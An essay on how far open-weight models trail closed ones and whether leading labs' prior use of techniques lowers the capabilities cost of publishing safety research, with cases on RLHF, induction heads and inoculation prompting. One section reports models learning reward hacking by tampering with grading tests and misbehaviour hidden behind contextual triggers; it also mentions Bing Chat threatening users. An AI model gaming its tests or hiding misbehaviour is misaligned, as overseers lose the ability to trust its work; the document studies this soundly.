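*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 at its release.

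Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. Its test is lenient, because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher raises the lag to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

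Other tests give longer lags. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity on another Epoch index (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models harder for public tests, so the private figure is probably more reliable.

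These lags put an upper limit on how long a secret technique can keep competitors behind after a model's release. Suppose a lab releases a model in January that depends on a secret technique, and an open-weight model matches it in May. By then competitors have found the technique, found a substitute, or made up for it with compute or copied data, so the secret has kept them behind for at most four months after the release.

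Lead time also includes the months before release. GPT-4 was announced seven months after pretraining, and adding that to a lag of four months gives a lead time of 11 months. A lab may also have tested the technique well before the training run. R1 came out about four months after o1-preview, but OpenAI's lead time was 14 months or more if Q* used the same method. Lead time can also continue after competitors catch up, if they get the same results by another method and nobody describes the original technique.

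### Compute, distillation and method

Differences in compute could produce a lag even if every developer used the same methods, so a lasting lead doesn't prove that a lab has unpublished techniques. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which all developers have the same algorithmic progress but only the frontier developer increases its spending on training. The others eventually catch up on tests with a maximum score, but the gap never closes on some measures without one, such as the length of task an AI model can complete.

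Epoch AI's estimates make it possible to compare some models while taking compute into account.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| R1, updated version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
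| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Ordinary progress, which cuts the compute needed for a given score fourfold each year, would cut it only by a factor of 1.4 in three months. If the leading labs' advantage came mainly from better methods, their followers should need more compute to reach the same score.

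Alibaba and OpenAI released models with almost identical compute within two weeks of each other, and Alibaba's scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss. The comparison gives no sign that OpenAI had a large advantage. It doesn't show that OpenAI had worse methods, because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap and OpenAI had reason to keep its best techniques out of gpt-oss.

Distillation is the main reason for caution. A follower that trains on a stronger model's outputs gets some of the benefit of the leader's compute and methods without discovering anything itself. The effect can be large, as DeepSeek found when it trained a smaller model on R1's solutions. Nobody outside Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot knows how much training on closed models' outputs helped them. If it helped a lot, the lag measures how fast followers can copy results, and the methods behind those results could stay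 secret for much longer.

Compute and method are also hard to separate because labs use compute to find new methods. Amodei pointed out that both DeepSeek and its American competitors had many more chips than they used to train their headline models, and used the extra chips partly to develop ideas. The training compute in the table excludes that work, so a model that looks efficient may have required a lot of earlier experimentation.

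### Stronger models inside the labs

All of these lags are measured from a model's public release, but labs may have had the same abilities for some time before that. In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

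That is enough to count as "credibly reported", and there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. In the replies Axios quoted, the companies discussed safety and the pace of releases, and neither disputed that such models exist.

An internal model could be stronger because of more compute rather than a new technique. The only training method Mills names as a driver of the recent gains is reinforcement learning, which has been public for years. Axios's sources were mainly worried about whether anyone could control these models, and the report does not describe how the companies built them.

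JS Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, suggested in September 2026 that the labs' pretraining teams could be seeing their compute multipliers rise sharply before the gains appeared in any released model. But he did not think the labs had specific hidden evidence that should make outsiders far more alarmed (transcript in Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). He was speaking two months before the Axios report and acknowledged that he was guessing.

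If OpenAI and Anthropic delay releases for safety reasons, open-weight developers will appear to catch up, even if they are falling further behind the labs' best internal models.

### Many small secrets or one large one

None of these figures can be used to calculate how often leading labs were already using techniques before they were published. Suppose a lab's private methods together cut the compute it needs by a factor of three. That saving could come from six techniques that each cut compute by a factor of 1.2, or from a single technique.

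Leading labs' early use of techniques that outsiders later publish is especially hard to detect in this kind of data. Once a technique is public, other developers can adopt it, and the regression counts the improvement as shared progress even if OpenAI had already been using it for a year. The developer term assumes that each company's advantage stays constant over the 30 months, so a head start of a few months would hardly affect it. The results might look much the same whether leading labs had used 10% or 90% of published techniques before publication.

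The data are better evidence of how much prior use has mattered than of how common it was. If the leading labs had private methods that cut their compute needs tenfold for years at a time, companies with a tenth of their compute should not have been able to match their released models within months, unless those companies relied mainly on distilling the labs' models. Prior use could still be very common, but most of the techniques involved would have to have small effects or spread quickly.

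## What does a paper change if a leading lab already had its result?

Even if a leading lab has a technique, a paper can change how soon everyone else uses it. The paper's effect on one developer is the time by which it brings forward that developer's use of the technique. It is zero if the developer already had the technique. Otherwise it lasts until the developer would have found the technique, hired someone who knew it or read it elsewhere:

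effect = min(F, H, R) − T

F, H and R are the dates when those three things would have happened without the paper, and T is the date when the paper lets the developer start. A negative value counts as zero.

*Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier than we otherwise would have.

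### Four developers

Suppose an outsider publishes a technique in month 0 and every developer can use it immediately. Developer A is already using it. Without the paper, B would have found it in month 4, C in month 12, and D never. The last column of the table shows what changes if B would have published its own discovery.

| Developer | Effect if A, B and C would have kept it secret | Effect if B would have published in month 4 |
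|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 months | 4 months |
| C | 12 months | 4 months |
| D | No limit | 4 months |

Over two years, the first column totals 40 months, or ten per developer, and the second totals 12, or three per developer. Hiring also limits how much time a paper saves. If C would have recruited an engineer from A in month 6, the paper saves C at most six months.

The answer also depends on whether one cares only about the frontier or also about how widely the technique spreads. Developer A has the technique first with or without the paper, so someone worried only about the frontier might conclude that the paper changed nothing. But if secrecy would have continued without the paper, publication means that two developers have the technique four months earlier and three have it 12 months earlier. Without the paper, the four developers would never all have had it.

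Even the frontier result assumes that A builds the strongest models. If C has far more compute, the frontier may not move until C adopts the technique, in which case the paper brings that move forward by up to a year.

Gaining a month matters only if the developer can use it. A commenter on Haggstrom's post gave the example of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is about a century old and which Google's early search engine relied on. Google would have been no worse off if mathematicians had proved the theorem 50 years later, but a delay of 200 years would have mattered. A training method that helps only models too large to build yet has no effect until someone can build them.

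The dates in the formula are hard to estimate. *Leading The Parade*, an essay on credit in science, suggests checking how long the ingredients of a discovery were available before anyone combined them. Claude Shannon founded information theory about 20 years after the main earlier work, with no new tool or data to explain the timing, so without him the field might have started decades later. Calculus would have been delayed little without Newton, because Leibniz also invented it. By this test, the Chinchilla paper probably led some labs to correct the error more than a few weeks earlier than they otherwise would have, since it had stood for 26 months.

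### "A lab already had it, so the paper didn't matter"

This inference fails most plainly when other leading labs lacked the technique, as Google evidently did when DeepMind published the Chinchilla result.

A paper can also affect a lab that already had the technique. The lab may have tested a method on a small model and doubted that it would work on a large one. If the paper convinces the lab to use the method in a major training run, the lab does so earlier than it would have otherwise. Google had hired two of the researchers behind Baidu's scaling curves, but it did not build a language model of GPT-3's size until OpenAI had shown what one could do.

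Publication can help even a lab that already uses a technique and is confident in it. Other people write faster code for it, students learn it and can then be hired, and competitors improve it, as DeepSeek did with Google's mixture-of-experts design. Suppose developer A in the example gets such an improvement in month 9 because outsiders could work on the technique, but would otherwise have had to wait until month 15. Publication has then saved A six months.

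Sometimes a lab's prior use of a technique is only presumed, as with OpenAI's supposed sale of RLHF models throughout 2021. If someone is 60% sure that a lab already had a technique, and thinks it would otherwise have needed ten more months to develop it, they would expect the paper to have saved the lab 0.4 × 10 = 4 months, rather than the zero they would get by treating the prior use as certain.

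The inference that a paper changed little is strongest when every leading lab already had the technique and we only care about progress at the frontier. The InstructGPT paper comes fairly close to this case, because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all knew RLHF well by then. It probably did little to make them start using RLHF sooner, though its practical details may still have helped them.

### What publishing GPT-3 changed

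The most detailed attempt to estimate such effects is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier. In 2022 Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models, and consulted about 30 people who worked on language models or AI governance. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings but not its code, data or weights, so he could examine how each decision to publish or withhold something had affected later developers.

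Meta and EleutherAI, an online collective, both set out to replicate GPT-3. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years after OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters.

| OpenAI's decision, or the general situation | Project | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published its training settings | GPT-NeoX-20B | 1 month saved | 0–3 months |
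| No suitable training code was public | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
| No suitable training code was public | OPT-175B | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them were lacking | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |

Cottier also estimated that knowing the settings saves 8% of the compute needed to replicate a model like GPT-3, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%.

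These effects are small compared with the two years that replication took. Cottier concluded that compute cost was the main obstacle, followed by the difficulty of hiring people who could train such large models. He estimated that Meta spent about $6 million on compute, including trial and error. A developer gains nothing from reading about a technique before it can afford to use it. If developer C in the earlier example had no money for a training run until month 10, the paper would save it two months instead of 12.

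According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that scaling improved them so predictably. Within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3. Cottier thought that published code and similar materials made little difference to the leading labs but mattered to Meta and EleutherAI.

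He estimated that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have taken six months (90% interval: one to 18 months) to discover either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities. In terms of the four developers, this is publication's effect on when a second developer has the result, since OpenAI had GPT-3 either way.

Labs also controlled when their results were published. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. He believed that both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he did not calculate by how much.

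Cottier had medium to high confidence in his account of what had happened and why. But he warned that his figures often spanned a factor of ten, that he was generalizing from a few cases in one field, and that many of his main conclusions relied more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The contrast between leaders and followers is more believable than any particular number of weeks. This contrast also fits the cases of mixture of experts and o1.

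### Attackers and defenders

The same question arises about misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing AI research does more to help people who would misuse it or people trying to stop them. One major factor is whether someone would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, which the paper calls counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves, learn it from each other or read it in another group's paper.

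Publication most helps groups that can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Which groups these are depends on what the researchers release. A new insight can help highly skilled groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled groups, because experts could write their own from the paper. Trained weights help groups that cannot afford the training run.

People defending a release often point out that a hostile government could have done the research anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that we should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. Most attackers have much less talent and compute than a government, and few outside the research community could have had the original idea.

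They apply the same reasoning to defenders, who are often large technology companies with strong research teams. If such a company would have found a technique in one month and the attackers in 12, publication saves the defender one month and the attackers 12. A leading lab's prior use can therefore make a paper more harmful on balance, because the defender learns less from it. Publication helps the defenders more when the attacker is a well-equipped government and the defenders are thousands of schools or small businesses.

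Defenders also need to be able to act on the knowledge. Software companies can often fix a newly disclosed flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. But criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and it is hard to stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They wrote this in 2020 and left out the general benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

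### Why individual effects don't add up

Adding up the effects of individual papers can give an absurd estimate of the effect of a whole literature. Haggstrom describes two groups who announced proofs of the same mathematical conjecture on the same day. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the next proof would have taken another ten years. If either paper had not appeared, the world would still have had the other, so the effect of each paper is zero. Together they brought the proof forward by ten years.

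Publishing could matter a lot to a whole field even if each paper alone changes little. Imagine five labs that each find two techniques a year. Exactly two labs find each technique, one month apart, so together they find five different techniques a year. If the first finder always publishes, every lab has all five. If it withholds one paper, the second finder publishes a month later and little changes. But if nobody publishes, each lab has only the techniques it found itself, which after ten years is 20 instead of 50.

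Adding up individual effects can also overstate the total. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* considers four organizations that are all necessary for one project. Removing any one of them loses the whole benefit, so their individual effects add up to four times what they achieved together. Direct preference optimization is partly like this, because the Stanford group needed both its own derivation and the labs' public data, and crediting the full result to each would count it more than once.

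*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends a measure from game theory in which the contributors' shares of credit always add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every possible order of arrival. In the case of the two proofs, whichever group comes first adds ten years and the other adds nothing, so each gets credit for five. Sempere also gives the example of ten people who all replicate and release GPT-2, where the first release does all the damage. Each person's individual effect is zero, but each gets a tenth of the blame.

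This is a sensible way to share credit or blame, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one person acted differently. If one of the ten had kept their copy private, the damage would have been the same. A researcher who wants to know what withholding a paper would achieve still needs the individual effect.

Philosophers have disagreed about which effects should guide a decision. Derek Parfit once argued that people make a mistake when they ignore what they do together. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) describes the supposed mistake as thinking that only the effects of the particular act are relevant. Parfit withdrew the argument in *What We Together Do* (1988), holding instead that each person should do whatever has the best expected results, treating other people's actions as part of the circumstances. If everyone does this, the group may still do worse than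 it could have, even though no member could have improved the outcome alone.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If everyone reasons that their paper is replaceable, everyone publishes, even when the field would have done better to wait.

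Parfit's advice suits a researcher with one paper and no influence over anyone else, provided the researcher allows for the chance that no replacement would appear. It suits people who write publication rules much less well, because their choice covers many papers and other labs may copy it. The embargo reported at DeepMind, for example, covers a class of papers, some of which may be each other's replacements. Adding up the delay from withholding each paper alone could therefore greatly underestimate the delay the embargo causes.

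## Does prior use by labs reduce the capabilities cost of a safety paper?

Safety research sometimes also helps developers build more capable AI. For example, OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to make models follow instructions, which also made them easier to sell. The *capabilities cost* of a safety paper is the harm it may do by helping developers build more capable AI sooner. That cost should be lower if leading labs already had everything useful in the paper. How much lower depends on who else reads it, and prior use can reduce the paper's safety benefit for the same reason.

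### The discount argument

The case for discounting the cost has four steps:

1. Leading labs already have the parts of the paper that would help them build stronger models, or would soon find them.
2. Those labs determine how soon dangerous AI arrives.
3. Publishing the paper therefore brings dangerous AI forward very little.
4. The paper's safety results help many people who lack them, so publishing does more good than harm.

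Step 1 combines two different claims, that a lab already uses a technique and that it "would soon find" the technique. Dated evidence can sometimes prove the first, and a lab that already uses a technique learns little from reading about it. The second is a guess about what would have happened without the paper.

The argument also applies only to publishing research, not to doing it. Suppose a safety team at a leading lab invents a technique and the lab builds it into its models. The lab would learn nothing new from a paper on the technique, but that doesn't show that inventing it was harmless, because the lab got it from the team.

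### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Paul Christiano led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and worked on RLHF at OpenAI until early 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), two months after ChatGPT came out. In a footnote added much later, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He thought this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

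He gave several reasons for thinking the capabilities cost was small. Training on good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF mattered little to profits at the time. As RLHF became more valuable, someone else became more certain to develop it. Safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He also argued that slowing commercial progress would only postpone it, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly.

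However, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that researchers could move on to its deeper problems, such as how to judge answers that people can't evaluate. More ambitious proposals, including having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same methods.

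Christiano's main critic in the comments, whom he calls Oliver, thought the capabilities cost was far higher. Oliver argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of that impact. He also doubted that others would have developed it soon, since no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had set up its own RLHF system.

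Christiano replied that OpenAI's RLHF model text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which was trained on highly rated answers without reinforcement learning. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

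Oliver and Christiano disagreed less than they first seemed to. Oliver estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion 2–5% of the total, and Christiano accepted that this was plausible. They then restated their views in terms of time in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

| What sped up AI | Whose guess | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
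|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT | Oliver | 8–16 weeks |

If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, Oliver's guess implies a capabilities cost of at least four to eight weeks. His figure was higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly toward building general AI. He also worried that more companies would join the race, which an estimate in weeks doesn't measure.

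Oliver later pointed to Bing Chat, which threatened and insulted some users in early 2023. He cited a guess by the blogger Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a product. Another commenter blamed poor training, because Bing Chat repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. A third suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones, which may matter most to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. That suggestion seems a reasonable way to reconcile the two sides, but nobody tested it.

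Christiano barely relies on prior use in his defense of RLHF. No lab had a product built on it in 2017, so he argues that others would have developed it by the time it mattered commercially. Other groups had published closely related work by 2019, which gives his claim some support. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is weaker evidence, because DeepMind co-wrote the 2017 paper and later hired Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on tuning language models with RLHF.

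### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a story introduces a character called Orla Venn and "Orla" appears again, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and makes "Venn" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it.

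Anthropic suggested that these heads might account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions, but called the evidence "preliminary and indirect". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that disabling the heads in small attention-only models confirms that they contribute to in-context learning. It adds that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

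Nine months after Anthropic's paper, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, turned this behavior into a test for a rival to attention. A *state space model* doesn't look back at every earlier token. It carries a fixed-size summary, x, and updates it with each new token, u:

x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i

This greatly reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but such models had been worse than transformers at language. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it had to remember several pairs and, when shown one item, give its partner.

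| Accuracy | Random guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction task | 5.0% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25.0% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The failures of two existing designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, showed the team what was missing. The new layer, H3, has one component that keeps recent tokens and another that can store a token for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies signals together to control what enters the long-term store and when it comes out. For the pair "a, 3", the layer stores the 3 because it follows an "a", then releases it when "a" appears again.

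H3 also did better than the older designs on real text. With 125 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for those designs and 20.6 for a transformer. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) A version of H3 that kept two attention layers reached 19.6.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalized H3 and extended the set of interpretability-based tests. Hyena used no attention, and at 335 million parameters it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less compute. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as FlashAttention.

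Anthropic's paper clearly influenced both designs, though it's hard to tell how much difference it made. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to other researchers, so they could have found some of the weakness without Anthropic's paper, but the induction task exposed it much more clearly.

### Did leading labs adopt them?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has used H3 or Hyena in a flagship model. These labs don't disclose enough about their architectures to rule it out, although OpenAI's gpt-oss models use attention in every layer.

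Open-weight models are easier to check. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the designs of 11 of the strongest in September 2026. None uses H3 or Hyena, and all 11 keep some form of attention. But five, all from Chinese developers, combine it with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention.

Those layers are distantly related to H3. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, simplified H3's architecture and used the induction task to explain why a model must choose what to remember. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the 8-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which has 24 layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, and only four attention layers. The Gated DeltaNet paper, which *SPARE* (2026) cites, presents its method as an improvement on Mamba-2. *Linear Attention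 Architectures* (2026) calls Kimi Delta Attention a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention also draw on a separate line of work on linear attention, so Anthropic's contribution to them is probably small.

In 2023 one could reasonably say that nothing had come of H3. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, evidently the safety researcher Lawrence Chan, wrote that as far as he knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had reached the best models. Evidence from 2026 makes this less reassuring, because an idea can reach strong models after several groups have changed it.

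The discount argument doesn't apply to this route. Anthropic's paper gave outsiders a test that helped them design a new architecture, which no lab could already have been using when the paper was published.

Interpretability research done outside the safety community can have similar effects. Christopher Potts of Stanford argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that studying oddities of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. One oddity is the *attention sink*, a token that absorbs attention when nothing relevant is available. gpt-oss addresses this with a learned attention bias.

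### Hobbhahn and Chan on whether to publish

Concern about H3 prompted Hobbhahn and Chan to ask, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), whether papers like Anthropic's should be public. They identified three ways such research could advance capabilities: it could directly reveal a better design, motivate someone else's design, or help developers test changes faster. They knew of no examples of the first, but they counted two recent papers that had induction heads as a core motivation, and the papers' researchers confirmed this.

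They recommended deciding case by case. Work with high potential to advance capabilities should go first to a small circle of trusted people, and work with little potential should be published widely. For work in between, the options were safety forums, preprints and conferences, each reaching a larger audience than the last, and one less concerned with safety. They also warned that most findings have little effect and a few have a very large one, so publishing five papers without harm is weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless.

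Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to be of much use for anything. One researcher they consulted thought that real alignment would require understanding a model like GPT-2 well enough to write it by hand, and expected that level of understanding to bring large capability gains. If so, interpretability research will advance capabilities more as it becomes more useful for safety.

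The other researchers disagreed about secrecy. Neel Nanda wanted a large, open field and thought that choosing good projects mattered more than deciding what to publish. Stephen Casper argued that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing. Nate Soares ideally wanted researchers to share results freely within a community committed not to use them for capabilities, and to keep them from everyone else.

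### What publication added to inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting*, a newer safety technique, shows what a lab can gain by publishing a method it may already use. Models sometimes learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, for example by tampering with the tests that grade their code, and this *reward hacking* can lead them to misbehave in unrelated situations. With inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so that learning to cheat doesn't teach it to misbehave more generally. The developer removes the instruction before deployment.

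Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning in 2025, but the company doesn't seem to have published when it began using inoculation prompting on Claude. Any use before the first papers on the method is therefore at best "only claimed".

Publication let other people test inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models trained with inoculation prompts were about as well behaved as models that never learned to cheat. It also reports on an alternative, training a model on invented documents to make it believe that cheating was compatible with good behavior. The model adopted the belief, but this didn't prevent misbehavior beyond cheating.

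Others found possible flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misbehavior "behind contextual triggers", and it cites a February 2026 post by Maxime Riché and nielsrolf that questions earlier results on inoculation. If so, a model may look safe only because the test prompt differs from the training prompt. A lab already using the method on a product would want to know this. A safety paper can therefore still be useful when the method is already in use, even to the lab that wrote it.

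### The symmetry objection

If labs already had a safety paper's capabilities content, they may have had its safety content too. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* raised this objection, arguing that Christiano's work was roughly neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters, and that one has to compare the harm with the benefit.

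The comparison can be written as

net benefit = b·t_s − c·t_c

where t_s and t_c are the number of months by which publication brings forward the use of the safety and capabilities content, b is the good done by each month of the first, and c is the harm done by each month of the second. Suppose c is three times b.

| Safety content arrives earlier by | Capabilities content arrives earlier by | Net benefit (b = 1, c = 3) |
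|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | +6 |
| 6 months | 1 month | +3 |
| 2 months | 2 months | −4 |

Halving both periods halves the result but doesn't change its sign. Prior use helps the case for publishing only if labs were closer to having the capabilities content than the safety content. Anyone who argues that labs would soon have found the capabilities content anyway must explain why this isn't equally true of the safety content.

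Christiano defended his work on RLHF by arguing that he started years before it was commercially important, so safety researchers gained time to study it while companies gained little. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed until models were stronger than GPT-3. He had expected methods like debate to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Much of the head start was therefore less useful than he had hoped, which weakens his case but doesn't make the work harmful.

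### Other objections and replies

Researchers outside a lab usually can't check whether it already uses a technique. Even careful observers believed that OpenAI was selling RLHF models in 2021, when it apparently wasn't. Someone inside a lab may know, but only about that lab, and may not be free to say.

Authors who want to publish also benefit from believing that labs already use their technique. Hobbhahn and Chan call publications the most relevant resource for an academic career. But some people err in the other direction. Nanda thought newcomers to interpretability worried far too much about the harm their work might do. A colleague with nothing to gain from the paper can help correct both biases.

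A safety paper may help followers even if the leading labs already use its technique. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the public frontier, so it's no longer safe to assume that followers don't matter. Even if a follower doesn't build the first dangerous system, its progress can add to the danger by leading the frontier labs to speed up, or by increasing the number of developers that have such systems.

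Withholding safety work also has drawbacks, because other researchers can't correct it, build on it or avoid repeating it, and it becomes harder to recruit people to a new field. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that so few people work on interpretability, compared with capabilities, that sharing interpretability work should help safety more in relative terms. Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, since each result reaches many more people who want stronger models than people who want safer ones. Deciding between these arguments requires knowing how useful a particular result is to each group.

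### Questions to answer before publishing

An author can replace the general claim that "the labs already know" with narrower questions.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| What in the paper would help someone build a stronger model? | The opinion of a person who trains models, after reading a draft |
| Which leading labs already use it, and in tests or in major runs? | Dated papers, released weights or confirmation from staff at each lab |
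| How soon would the others find it? | The age of its ingredients, and any similar work in progress |
| Which followers could use it? | The compute, data and skill it requires |
| Do the labs already have the safety result? | The same evidence as for the capabilities content |
| Who would use or test the safety result? | Named groups and what each would do with it |
| Would a smaller release achieve most of this? | A draft without the sensitive details, tried on a few intended readers |

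Some answers will remain guesses. Anthropic could have put all these questions to every leading lab in March 2022 without learning about H3, which came from a university group nine months later. A paper that explains why transformers work so well gives many people a starting point, so what a few labs already know should count for less than it would for a paper about one specific training trick. When the answers are unclear, researchers can show the work to a small group first and publish it later, but they can't take it back once it is public.
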